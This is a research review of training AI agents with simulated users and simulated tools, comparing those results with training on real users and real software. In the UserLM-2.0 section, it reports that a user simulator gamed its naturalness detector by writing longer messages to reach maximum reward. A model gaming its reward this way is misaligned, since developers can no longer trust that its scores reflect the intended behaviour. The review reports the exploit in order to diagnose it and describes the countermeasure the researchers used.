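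Training collapsed when each turn received only its own reward. In the guessing game, a question that rules out half the possible answers earns no immediate reward, so this method gives it no more credit than a useless question.

The agents trained in five of the environments and encountered the other three only during testing. The table shows the smaller agent's scores.

| Environment | Used in training | Before training | After training |
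|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Finding a hidden number rule | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Customer service (tau-bench) | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Solving a story puzzle | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Persuading the user | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Guessing what the user is thinking of | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Uncovering an unstated intention | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Answering questions by web search | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

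The agent improved mostly in the environments it trained in. The guessing game is the best evidence of a more general skill, but the gain there is five games in a test set of 41.

Qian and colleagues also trained agents with GPT-4o as the user instead of Qwen3-32B, and these agents generally scored higher. However, GPT-4o also played the user in the test, which gave them an advantage. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this match probably explains the improvement, yet still conclude that stronger simulated users help training. They have better support for their finding that skills learned with the cheaper Qwen3-32B carried over to GPT-4o, although the agents had already seen GPT-4o's style in the dialogues they imitated.

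A small study in *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rank training users by size. It compared an agent trained with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user to one trained with a 120-billion-parameter user from the same model family. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better with its own training user, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed.

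### A user trained to behave like a person

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train agents with two different simulated users. One was played by GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, and the other by a 9-billion-parameter model, also called MIMESIS, that they had trained to play users. They then tested the agents only with users that neither had trained with.

The user simulator MIMESIS first learned to predict the human's next message in recorded conversations with AI assistants. It then learned to write a private thought before each message, using a collection in which people had reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the assistant's reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for 13 kinds of difficult behaviour found in the same collection, such as hiding a criterion, raising demands step by step, or not answering a clarifying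 question. The reward depended on whether the behaviour appeared at a suitable moment, sounded natural and fitted the facts of the task, with a penalty for describing the behaviour instead of showing it.

The agents then trained in environments set up as in UserRL. The table averages their scores over two groups of test users.

| Test users | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
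|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 26.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Four models built to simulate people | 26.2 | 29.7 | 31.4 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine users. Its lead was about 3.4 points in both groups, but it should have been larger in the second if the agent had benefited only from test users that resembled MIMESIS. It led by more than four points even with GPT-5.6, presumably the test user most closely related to the other agent's training user.

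The experiment compares only two training users, and they differ in several ways. MIMESIS may train better agents because it resembles people, because it is harder to please or because its behaviour varies more. Training an agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, instructed to show the same 13 behaviours, would help narrow down the explanation. Phan and colleagues mention earlier work in which such written instructions made models exaggerate, so the result might depend on how well GPT-5.5 followed the instructions.

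The coaching in the last column uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a rollout, a coach, also a language model, reads what the simulated user thought and said in response to one of the agent's messages. It writes a short note on how that message could have been better. A copy of the agent then reads the note and recalculates the probability of every token in the original message. If $p$ is a token's probability without the note and $p'$ its probability with the note, the token gets the weight

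$$g = \sigma\big(\beta(\log p' - \log p)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight reacts. An extra term in the update reinforces tokens in proportion to $g$, so the agent learns most from the parts of its message that the advice supports. The finished agent never sees any notes or thoughts.

The simulated user's thoughts are artificial, so coaching might have taught the agent to please MIMESIS in particular. This is unlikely, because coaching improved scores with all nine test users. However, all nine were language models, and Phan and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

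### When part of the reply is lost

Bao and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from practising with users who leave things out, as real customers may. They damaged the user's messages after the simulator had written them. In the harshest version, each sentence has a 0.4 probability of being replaced by the word "inaudible". A simulated Dana might write, "Please cancel the lamp. The order number is 4471," and only the first sentence would reach the agent. The simulator still sees the complete message, so it continues as if Dana had given the agent the number.

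This method keeps the task, the user's knowledge and the user's personality the same, whereas prompting for a vague customer could change all three. Bao and colleagues trained agents with either complete or damaged replies, then tested each agent with both. They used the retail tasks of tau2-bench and the booking tasks of ToolWOZ. The table shows success rates.

| Tasks and size of agent | Trained and tested with complete replies | Trained with complete, tested with damaged | Trained and tested with damaged replies |
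|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, 4 billion | 53.9% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| tau2-bench, 2 billion | 40.2% | 33.3% | 38.9% |
| ToolWOZ, 4 billion | 85.5% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| ToolWOZ, 2 billion | 74.9% | 63.7% | 62.1% |

Damaged replies made every agent less successful, and training with them did not reliably help. The one apparent gain, for the smaller agent on tau2-bench, is small enough to be noise in a test with only 34 tasks. Mixing damaged and complete replies, or increasing the damage gradually, did no better with this training method.

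The agents needed to know which missing detail mattered, and asking more questions did little to help. In ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask for missing information five times as often, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues also took 150 moments where a needed detail seemed to have been lost and tried different continuations from each. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it, at that moment, recovered 41% of this gain, or 25% in the cases that passed a later check. Asking after every damaged reply recovered only 12%.

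GRPO is poorly suited to teaching this because it rewards or penalises a whole rollout at once, and the outcome here often depends on whether the order number happened to get through.

Bao and colleagues' own method, STAGPO, compares turns that began in the same situation. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and what its latest tool calls achieved. The training program uses these notes to find turns from different rollouts where the agent had reached the same point. Leaving out a limit on extreme values, a turn's advantage becomes

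$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \frac{G_{i,t} - \bar{G}}{\sigma},$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of rollout $i$. $G_{i,t}$ is the rollout's final reward, reduced slightly for every turn still to come, $\bar{G}$ is its average over the matching turns, and $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards for the task. If two agents both lack the order number, and one asks for it while the other guesses, the added term compares those two choices directly.

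On ToolWOZ with damaged replies, the smaller agent reached 76.8% with STAGPO. From the same starting point, it reached 62.5% with GRPO, and 60.1% when it wrote the notes but GRPO did not use them. The gain therefore seems to come from comparing turns rather than from taking notes. Part of the lead comes from the starting point, because GRPO reached 72.0% without the initial imitation stage that STAGPO requires.

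With STAGPO, the choice of training user made little difference to the larger agent. It succeeded in 80.8% of damaged conversations after training only on complete replies, and in 81.5% after training on damaged ones. CM2's training had collapsed when every step got its own advantage, but those advantages came from a judge's noisy verdicts on each step. STAGPO instead keeps the advantage of the whole rollout and adds a term derived from the final outcome.

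The same model wrote the user's replies in training and in the tests, and no people took part. The agent can also tell from the word "inaudible" that something is missing, a clue it would not get from a customer who forgot to mention a date.

### What a simulator's own reward is for

Simulators such as MIMESIS learn from rewards too, and each part of the reward guards against a particular way of being a bad user. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, set out the parts most clearly. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, has 8 billion parameters and imitates people who chat with an AI assistant. It starts from recorded conversations, like MIMESIS, and then learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

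$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

*Coverage* is the share of the task's goals that the simulated user mentions, as judged by a language model. It prevents the simulator from drifting off the task and leaving out goals. The simulator is given only a summary of the task, while the judge has the full list of goals, so the simulator can't get full coverage by rewording its instructions.

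*Naturalness* is 1 if a small detector model classifies the user's messages as written by a real person, and 0 otherwise. Without this term, the simulator could state every goal in its first message.

*Termination* adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after mentioning every goal, subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too early, and adds nothing if it never says goodbye.

*Quality* is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts talking like the assistant. It multiplies the other terms, so any of these faults makes the whole reward 0.

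Suppose a simulated Dana has three goals and mentions two of them naturally before leaving. She earns 0.67 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.47. If she states all three in artificial sentences and ends properly, she earns 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. The reward is therefore higher for a natural user who forgets a goal than for an unnatural one who mentions them all. That may suit research on conversation, but in an environment like tau-bench, the agent would lose its whole reward because of the forgotten goal. To train such agents, a developer would have to give coverage more weight.

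The simulator can exploit the detector that scores its naturalness. When Gul and colleagues trained the detector only once, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. They therefore retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, so that such exploits soon stop working.

In the study, a conversation counts as valid if it has no quality faults, ends explicitly, covers at least 80% of the goals and passes at least one of three detectors.

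| Simulator | Natural conversations | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier simulator | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 after imitation only | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| With a detector that is never retrained | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| With a language model rating naturalness | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Without a naturalness reward | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Without a termination reward | 71.0% | 18.1% |
| UserLM-2.0, full method | 71.8% | 46.2% |
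| Real people | 100% | 80.2% |

A poor measure of naturalness was worse than none, because the simulator learned whatever the measure rewarded. Reinforcement learning clearly taught the simulator to stay on task and end conversations properly, but even the full method may not have made it more natural. Two of the three detectors recognised its messages as artificial more easily than those of the version that had only imitated people, and only Pangram, a commercial detector, rated them as more human. On tasks with seven goals, only 12.6% of the simulator's conversations were valid.

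Gul and colleagues trained and tested their simulator with the same assistant, and they did not use the simulator to train an agent. UserLM-2.0 was trained on ordinary chat, which doesn't involve tasks such as checking an account or restarting a phone.

### A simulator that expects the old agent

An agent changes during training, so a simulator built from recorded conversations soon interacts with an agent unlike the one in the recordings. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can spoil the results even if the simulator writes perfectly realistic messages.

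The problem comes from labels that developers attach after reading a whole conversation. Suppose customers in the recordings grew angry because the agent was unhelpful, and a developer labels them "easily frustrated". A simulator trained on these labels learns to sound angry whenever it receives that label. It will then sound angry even with a new agent that answers every question well, because the label reflects how customers reacted to the old agent's mistakes.

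In their numerical example, a shop assistant can recommend one of two items. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second item 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations end in a purchase. The developer labels each conversation "bought" or "did not buy" and trains a simulator to act out a given label. If half of the simulated customers are labeled "bought", half will buy, whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends the first item should succeed 80% of the time but still scores 50%.

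Tennenholtz and colleagues discuss testing agents, but the same simulator would be useless for training. An agent that always chose the worse item would also succeed half the time, so it would not learn from the reward to choose the better one.

The distortion grows with the length of the conversation. To correct for it, a researcher could weight each simulated conversation by how much more or less likely it would be with real users. If each turn adds at least $\eta$ to the uncertainty of these weights, their variance after $T$ turns is at least

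$$(1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, this is 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty. A few conversations then dominate the average, which makes the corrected result unreliable.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three solutions. Developers can restrict the simulator's instructions to facts settled before the conversation, such as the customer's goal or level of patience. They can have the simulator infer the customer's mood at every turn, using only what has been said so far. Or they can tell the simulator which agent it is dealing with.

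The briefs in tau-bench follow the first rule because they exist before the agent says anything. MIMESIS's private thoughts resemble the second solution. UserLM-2.0 is at greater risk of this problem because its developers extracted each user's goals from the whole recorded conversation. Some of those goals may have arisen only because of something the assistant said, and a simulated user would pursue them even with an assistant that never said it.

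### How little has been tested with people

| Study | User in training | User in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The same model, plus GPT-4.1 in the temperature experiment |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS | Nine other language models |
| Bao and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, with complete or damaged replies | The same model, with complete or damaged replies |
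| Qian and colleagues | Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o | GPT-4o, plus people in two games |

Testing with a different language model reveals habits that work only with one simulator, but not habits that work with language models in general. Phan and colleagues mention one closely related study by Suh and colleagues, which varied the training simulator and tested the resulting assistants with 283 people as well as with other simulators.

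Qian and colleagues had people play the user in the guessing game and the story puzzle, two of their eight environments. Their agents did better with people than with GPT-4o in that role. In the guessing game, the smaller agent scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with GPT-4o, equivalent to 32 and 25 games out of 41. The larger agent's results were equivalent to 32 games with people and 23 with GPT-4o. In the story puzzle, the smaller agent scored 0.30 with people and 0.18 with GPT-4o.

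The transcripts suggest that the agent did better with people in the game because they treated it as a joint effort and gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past but not very long ago. GPT-4o usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". In tau-bench, by contrast, the agent usually did worse with people than with simulated customers. Whether a simulated user is easier to work with than a person therefore depends on the task and the simulator's instructions.

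The higher scores show that the agents were able to use people's help, but they don't show that the agents learned to do so by training with a simulated user. Qian and colleagues don't report how an untrained agent scored with people, and such an agent might have benefited from the same hints.

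## Do agents trained on simulated tools do as well on real ones?

Training on simulated tools is useful only if the skills carry over to real tools, so the agents have to be tested on real ones. In *PhGPO* (2026), a language model writes the tools' replies in both training and testing. Its scores can show that one training method beats another in the simulator, but not how agents trained with either method would handle real software.

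Testing an agent on real tools shows whether training on simulated tools helped. To find out whether it helped as much as training on real tools would have, researchers need a second agent that starts from the same model and practises the same tasks with real tools. Few studies include one, and in those that do, the two agents usually differ in more than their tools.

### The same tasks with and without running code

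Agent World Model comes closest to testing this. It compares agents trained on 3,315 tasks in 526 of its executable environments with agents trained on the same tasks and tools, except that GPT-5 wrote the replies that the tools' code would have produced. All the agents then took three tests. One of these, MCP-Universe, connects agents to real servers for services such as maps and financial data.

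| Test | Size of agent | Before training | Simulated tools | Executed tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCL | 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCL | 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| tau2-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| tau2-bench | 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| tau2-bench | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
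| MCP-Universe | 8 billion | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Training on executed tools produced the better agent in all nine comparisons. Training on simulated tools improved on the untrained agent in only four and made it worse in another four. Some of the gaps are small, especially on MCP-Universe. Its scores are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, so the 8-billion-parameter agents would have completed 20 tasks after training on executed tools and 11 after training on simulated ones.

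The developers credit their databases, which keep the state consistent from one call to the next. Their figures suggest that the databases helped mainly through the reward. With simulated tools, the judge presumably had only the transcript. When the developers compared reward methods, agents trained on executed tools with a transcript-only judge did about as well as those trained on simulated tools, scoring higher in four of the nine comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. The average difference was 0.1 points.

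This comparison is rough, because individual scores differed by up to five points in either direction. But the agents with executed tools did not keep most of their lead when the judge no longer had access to the database, which suggests that accurate replies were not the main benefit of running the code.

### Simulated copies of existing environments

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for simulation. Its system, DreamGym, imitates three existing environments: WebShop, a mock online shop; ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in a text-based world; and WebArena, which contains working copies of websites.

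The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on recorded steps from the real environments. For each step, another model wrote an explanation of why the action led to the next state, and the simulator learned to produce such an explanation before predicting the next state. While the agent trains, the simulator reads the task, the rollout so far and similar steps from a store of past experience. It also decides whether the agent has earned the reward.

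Chen and colleagues trained three agents with each of two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and the older PPO. The table shows the average of the six resulting success rates for each environment.

| Environment | 80,000 real steps | Simulated steps only | Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

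The DreamGym paper describes purely simulated training as on par with real training in WebShop and ALFWorld, but simulated training did worse in 10 of the 12 comparisons there. In WebArena, it did better in all six comparisons. Real training barely worked in WebArena because the websites are slow to run and hard to reset. The paper's text puts DreamGym's success rates on WebArena above 30%, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.

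DreamGym also gave its agents better practice tasks. It finds tasks that the agent completes about half the time and writes harder variations of them, while the agents trained in the real environments had only the original tasks. Without this task generator, DreamGym's success rate fell from 63.9% to 57.3% in WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena. The full system's scores match those of two particular agents, which scored 65.0% and 7.3% when trained in the real environments. So on the original tasks alone, simulated training did well below real training in WebShop and no better in WebArena.

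Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, explain why tasks of medium difficulty teach more. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$, and some simplifying assumptions hold, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

$$p(1-p).$$

The variance of a pass-or-fail result is 0.25 for a task that the agent completes half the time and 0.09 for one that it completes a tenth of the time. The system therefore rewards the task-writing model when the agent's success rate is close to 50%, and this produced a better agent than training on randomly generated tasks did. A developer with executable tools could select tasks in the same way, but would also have to write the stored data for each new task.

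The last column of DreamGym's table is stronger evidence for simulation. Agents that practised in the simulator and then took 5,000 real steps beat agents with 80,000 real steps in nine of the 12 WebShop and ALFWorld comparisons. The reduction in real steps is smaller than it looks, because the 5,000 excludes the recorded steps used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues tried between 2,000 and 20,000 recorded steps, and 10,000 were enough to train an agent that succeeded in more than half of WebShop's tasks.

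Simia's agents did better with simulated office tools than with the real ones, but the tests were small. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, follow the same selection of tasks and count 26 tasks with two applications and 46 with three. By those counts, the simulator's lead was about one task in one group and three in the other.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* attributes the lead to the simulator's more detailed error messages. If that is right, the agent trained on the simulator did better because the simulator differed from the real tool. Adding explanations to the real tool's error messages during training might have the same effect.

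For customer service, the paper doesn't compare agents trained on simulated tools with agents trained on real ones. On tau2-bench, reinforcement learning with simulated tools raised one agent's average from 49.3 to 51.0 and another's from 40.1 to 42.8. Most of Simia's improvement had come earlier, when the agents imitated simulated conversations.

### Searching a web that does not exist

The comparison between ZeroSearch and a real search engine is better matched. Sun and colleagues trained agents with simulated search and agents with real search on the same two collections of questions, using the same reward. They then tested all the agents with Google on seven collections, five of which were not used in training. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated search engine did about as well as those trained with a real one, and agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter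 model did better.

The simulated engine had one feature that the real one lacked. Its prompt asks for either useful or "noisy" documents, and noisy ones become more common as training goes on. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability at the start and $p_e$ the probability at the end. Halfway through training, the probability has made only a third of its total rise. The agent can therefore learn to search and answer with mostly helpful pages before it has to cope with bad ones. A real search engine returns good and bad pages in no particular order, so the schedule may explain some or all of the advantage.

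The Qwen Team used difficulty even more deliberately. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the team trained its simulator on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. But for search, the team had it simulate a web about 1,000 invented worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts. One world covers the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but made-up phone models.

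The team fixed the answers before any agent started searching. A program ran a query on the database, and a language model then wrote a question to fit the result. A simplified query for the smartphone world might be:

```sql
SELECT model, units_sold
FROM phones
WHERE year = 2029
ORDER BY units_sold DESC
LIMIT 3;
```

The question would be which three phones sold best in 2029 and how many of each sold. As in ZeroSearch, a false page cannot change the correct answer. The environment thus combines simulated tools with an answer key produced by running code.

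Invented facts also force the agent to search. An agent that knows the answer to a real question can ignore the search results and still earn the reward, but it can't have memorized a sales ranking from a newly invented world. It also has less reason to mistake the simulator's inventions for facts about the real world.

The team instructed the simulator to keep complete answers out of its search results. The extracts on the results page contain only hints, so the agent has to open the pages and combine what it finds. In its written reasoning, the simulator checks that its reply to an unrelated query does not reveal the answer. ZeroSearch's engine is also given the answer but is not instructed to withhold it.

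The agents then took WideSearch, a test in which they fill in tables with information from the real web. The main score measures how many of the table's cells are right. This score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for an agent with 35 billion parameters and from 70.1 to 74.0 for one with 397 billion. When trained with a live search engine, the smaller agent reached 45.6 over the first 60 steps.

Both agents started from the same model, but they must have trained on different questions. The invented facts appear on no real website, so a live search engine could not answer questions about them. This difference may account for part of the 4.7-point gap. Sixty steps is also a short run, and the agent with live search might have caught up later.

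The agents' behavior suggests that the deliberate difficulty mattered too. Both agents went from about five searches per task to 3.5. But the agent trained in the invented worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to four, while the agent trained with live search dropped to 1.5. Real search extracts often contained enough to answer the training questions, so the live-search agent learned to skip the pages. That hurts performance on WideSearch, where a single table may need facts from many pages.

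A developer could make a live search engine equally difficult to use by shortening its extracts. The Qwen Team's comparison doesn't include an agent trained this way, so it is clearer evidence for training on a harder search task than for training on a simulated one.

### What the simulator has to know

Replies from office software and databases depend on what the agent has done, unlike search results. The Qwen Team's simulator was of little use for these tools until its prompt described their underlying state.

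To create the training tasks, the team had strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, solve problems with real tools and kept only the rollouts that passed automatic checks. The team then turned each rollout into a prompt for the simulator. In the version the paper calls "controlled", the prompt summarizes the hidden state, such as the database's contents and the user's permissions, and specifies the final state required for the task to count as done. It also includes instructions to make the work harder, for instance by returning an error or a partial result.

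The team compared this version with plain simulation, which lacked the control instructions. Both tests used running tools and checked the results by code.

| Test | Before training | Plain simulation | Controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark, overall | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| MCPMark, files | 16.7 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| MCPMark, Postgres database | 28.6 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
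| MCPMark, Notion | 25.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| MCPMark, GitHub | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

*Qwen-AgentWorld* concludes that plain simulation gave no meaningful gain because the simulator had too little information to respond faithfully. Plain simulation improved the MCPMark score by 3.1 points, or about four of its 127 tasks, which could be chance, while controlled simulation produced a gain of about 16 tasks. The Postgres database results don't fit the conclusion well, since most of the improvement there came with plain simulation.

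The controlled version gave the simulator information about what is in the database and also had it return partial results, so the experiment cannot show which change produced the gain. The information could help the simulator reply correctly, while partial results make the agent practise asking for the rest. Testing each change alone would separate their effects. The experiment also had no agent that practised with the real tools, so the paper's claim that simulation surpasses real training rests on the search results.

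The quality of the simulator mattered in a further experiment. OpenClaw is an open platform on which agents handle everyday digital work, such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The team extracted user requests and starting states, including the installed applications and file layout, from a few real rollouts. It varied these to make 4,000 simulated environments, each with a rubric describing the desired end state. The team then trained the same agent with two different simulators.

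| Simulator | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, the trained simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The trained simulator also outscored Qwen3.6-Plus on AgentWorldBench by about eight points. This is some of the best evidence that a more accurate simulator trains a better agent, although it comes from one pair of models. In SynthAgent's experiments, a larger simulator brought no benefit, perhaps because the rubric gave no credit for accuracy.

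Lee and colleagues directly tested whether a simulator needs a record of what the agent has already done. Their system, SimSAT, simulates 1,062 tool functions in 65 invented applications. In one example, the agent has to remove every dish over $20 from a food delivery cart. The simulator generates a cart with five dishes, and after the agent removes the two that cost more than $20, the cart contains the other three. In a second version, the simulator receives only the current call and the function's description, so it has no record of which dishes were in the cart.

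The full simulator trained better agents than the forgetful one, which kept no record of earlier calls, in all 28 comparisons across seven models and four sets of test tasks. The full simulator's lead ranged from 3 to 27 points. A 9-billion-parameter model completed 25.2% of the standard AppWorld tasks before training, 58.7% after training with the forgetful simulator and 74.5% after training with the full one. In this case, the forgetful simulator produced about two-thirds of the full simulator's improvement.

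### Imitating a teacher in a simulated application

SimSAT's agents could learn a lot from a poor simulator partly because they learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. A large open model, GLM-5.1, served as both teacher and simulator. The teacher attempted each task, a judge discarded the rollouts it marked as wrong, and the smaller agents learned to imitate the remaining 13,506.

An agent trained this way cannot exploit the simulator, because the two never interact. If the simulator wrongly accepts an order number, the agent sees one bad example and copies a mistake only if the teacher made one.

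Some false successes get into the training data. When people checked 100 rollouts that the judge had accepted, they disagreed with it on eight. The simulator also made mistakes, even though Lee and colleagues used code to check the form of each reply and a language model to check its content. In a later review of 1,000 rollouts, a judge rated 96% of the replies valid. At about 27 calls per rollout, that means an average of about one invalid reply per rollout.

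The reviewers also looked at 469 lookups whose correct result depended on an earlier change, and only 88.7% of the replies were valid. This is far better than the scores for changed states in EnvSimBench, but the standard was looser because Lee and colleagues' judge looked only at the visible reply and had no real tool to compare it with.

The main advantage of simulation in this study was variety. Lee and colleagues always trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 3,524 rollouts, but varied the number of fields they came from, such as finance and travel. The model's overall score on AppWorld and OfficeBench rose from 62.5% with three fields to 67.7% with all twelve. Variety also helps with executable tools. Agent World Model's smallest agent got much worse after training in ten environments, but improved with 100 and even more with 526.

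Lee and colleagues did not compare SimSAT with the same teacher working in executable applications. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* compares imitation learning on equal amounts of simulated and real data. Agents trained on simulated rollouts did about as well as those trained on real ones on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a collection of web and computer tasks, and better on tau2-bench. But the simulated and real rollouts came from different teachers. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the simulated ones, while GPT-4 produced the real ones for AgentBench, so a stronger teacher may have made up for less accurate tools.

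### The results side by side

The table covers the main experiments that tested agents on executable tools. "Real" in the last column means training with executed tools or a live search engine.

| System and simulator | What the simulator sees | Source of the reward | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model's comparison: GPT-5 | Same tasks and tools as the executable version | Judge, presumably without database evidence | BFCL, tau2-bench, MCP-Universe | Worse than real in 9 of 9 |
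| DreamGym, by Chen and colleagues: trained 8B model | Task, rollout so far, similar past steps | The simulator | WebShop, ALFWorld | Worse than real in 10 of 12 |
| DreamGym | The same | The simulator | WebArena | Better than real in 6 of 6 |
| Simia: o4-mini | Tool descriptions, sample rollout, rollout so far | The same model as judge | OfficeBench | 64.7 and 34.5, against 60.8 and 28.6 for real |
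| ZeroSearch, by Sun and colleagues: trained 7B or 14B model | Query, question and answer | Checker with known answers | Google search | 7B equal to real, 14B better |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, invented worlds | Invented facts, instructions to withhold answers | Answers from database queries | WideSearch | 50.3, against 45.6 for real |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, controlled | Hidden state, required outcome, planned errors | Required outcome, set in advance | Tool Decathlon, MCPMark | Up 3.7 and 12.3; no real training |
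| Qwen-AgentWorld, OpenClaw | Starting state and request | Rubric | Claw-Eval, QwenClawBench | Up 4.3 and 7.1; no real training |
| SimSAT, by Lee and colleagues: GLM-5.1 | Function descriptions, task, earlier calls | None; a judge filters examples to imitate | AppWorld, OfficeBench | Up 6 to 50 points; no real training |

### Other explanations for the gains

An agent's improvement after training in a simulator is weak evidence for that particular simulator, because some models improve with almost any relevant training. The Qwen Team trained its 35-billion-parameter agent, without any tool calls, to predict what an environment would return after a given action. The agent's WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2. Training in the invented worlds had raised it by 16.3 points, only 3.5 more. The prediction training also raised the agent's scores on tests of command-line work, from 33.3 to 39.6,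 and on BFCL, from 62.3 to 71.3.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the improvement to the agent's habit of predicting a result before it acts. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before training, the agent kept changing how the server routes mail. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown address before routing its mail, and it added the address to the list of known recipients. Across a set of such tasks, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

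Training data that resembles the test can also make an environment look better than it is. Simia's customer-service conversations were generated from about 5,000 existing ones written for tau-bench's airline and shop, and its office examples use OfficeBench's functions. When Lee and colleagues trained models on Simia's published data, the smallest model's score on OfficeBench tasks with two applications rose from 22.8% to 40.4%. A 14-billion-parameter model's score fell from 33.2% to 6.5% on AppWorld, whose applications the data does not cover. The format may explain part of that drop, because AppWorld requires the agent to write Python code.

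Agents trained in executable environments can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent scored 39.4 on tau2-bench, compared with 33.5 for Agent World Model's, but the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler's environments may overlap with that benchmark. On BFCL, training lowered the EnvScaler agent's score from 53.8 to 36.8, while Agent World Model's rose to 65.9.

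The training method can change a result as much as the tools do. Lee and colleagues found that SynthAgent's data also made models worse on AppWorld, and they blame SynthAgent's reuse of stored replies. But they trained their models to imitate the data, whereas SynthAgent's developers designed it for reinforcement learning and reported gains from using it that way.

The amount of computing used is also hard to compare. DreamGym's comparison counts only real steps, not simulated ones. Chen and colleagues do report that training for WebArena took between a third and a fifth of the time and processor hours needed with the real websites. ZeroSearch avoids search service fees, but it used four of its eight processors only to run the simulated search engine.

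Every comparison between simulated and real training favoured the kind of environment that the researchers had built. Agent World Model, which builds executable environments, found that simulation did worse. DreamGym, Simia, ZeroSearch and Qwen-AgentWorld, which build simulators, reported that simulation did as well or better. A team naturally puts more work into its own system than into the alternative, for example by writing better prompts or choosing better tasks. The retests of Simia and SynthAgent have the same weakness, because Lee and colleagues ran them to show the advantages of SimSAT.
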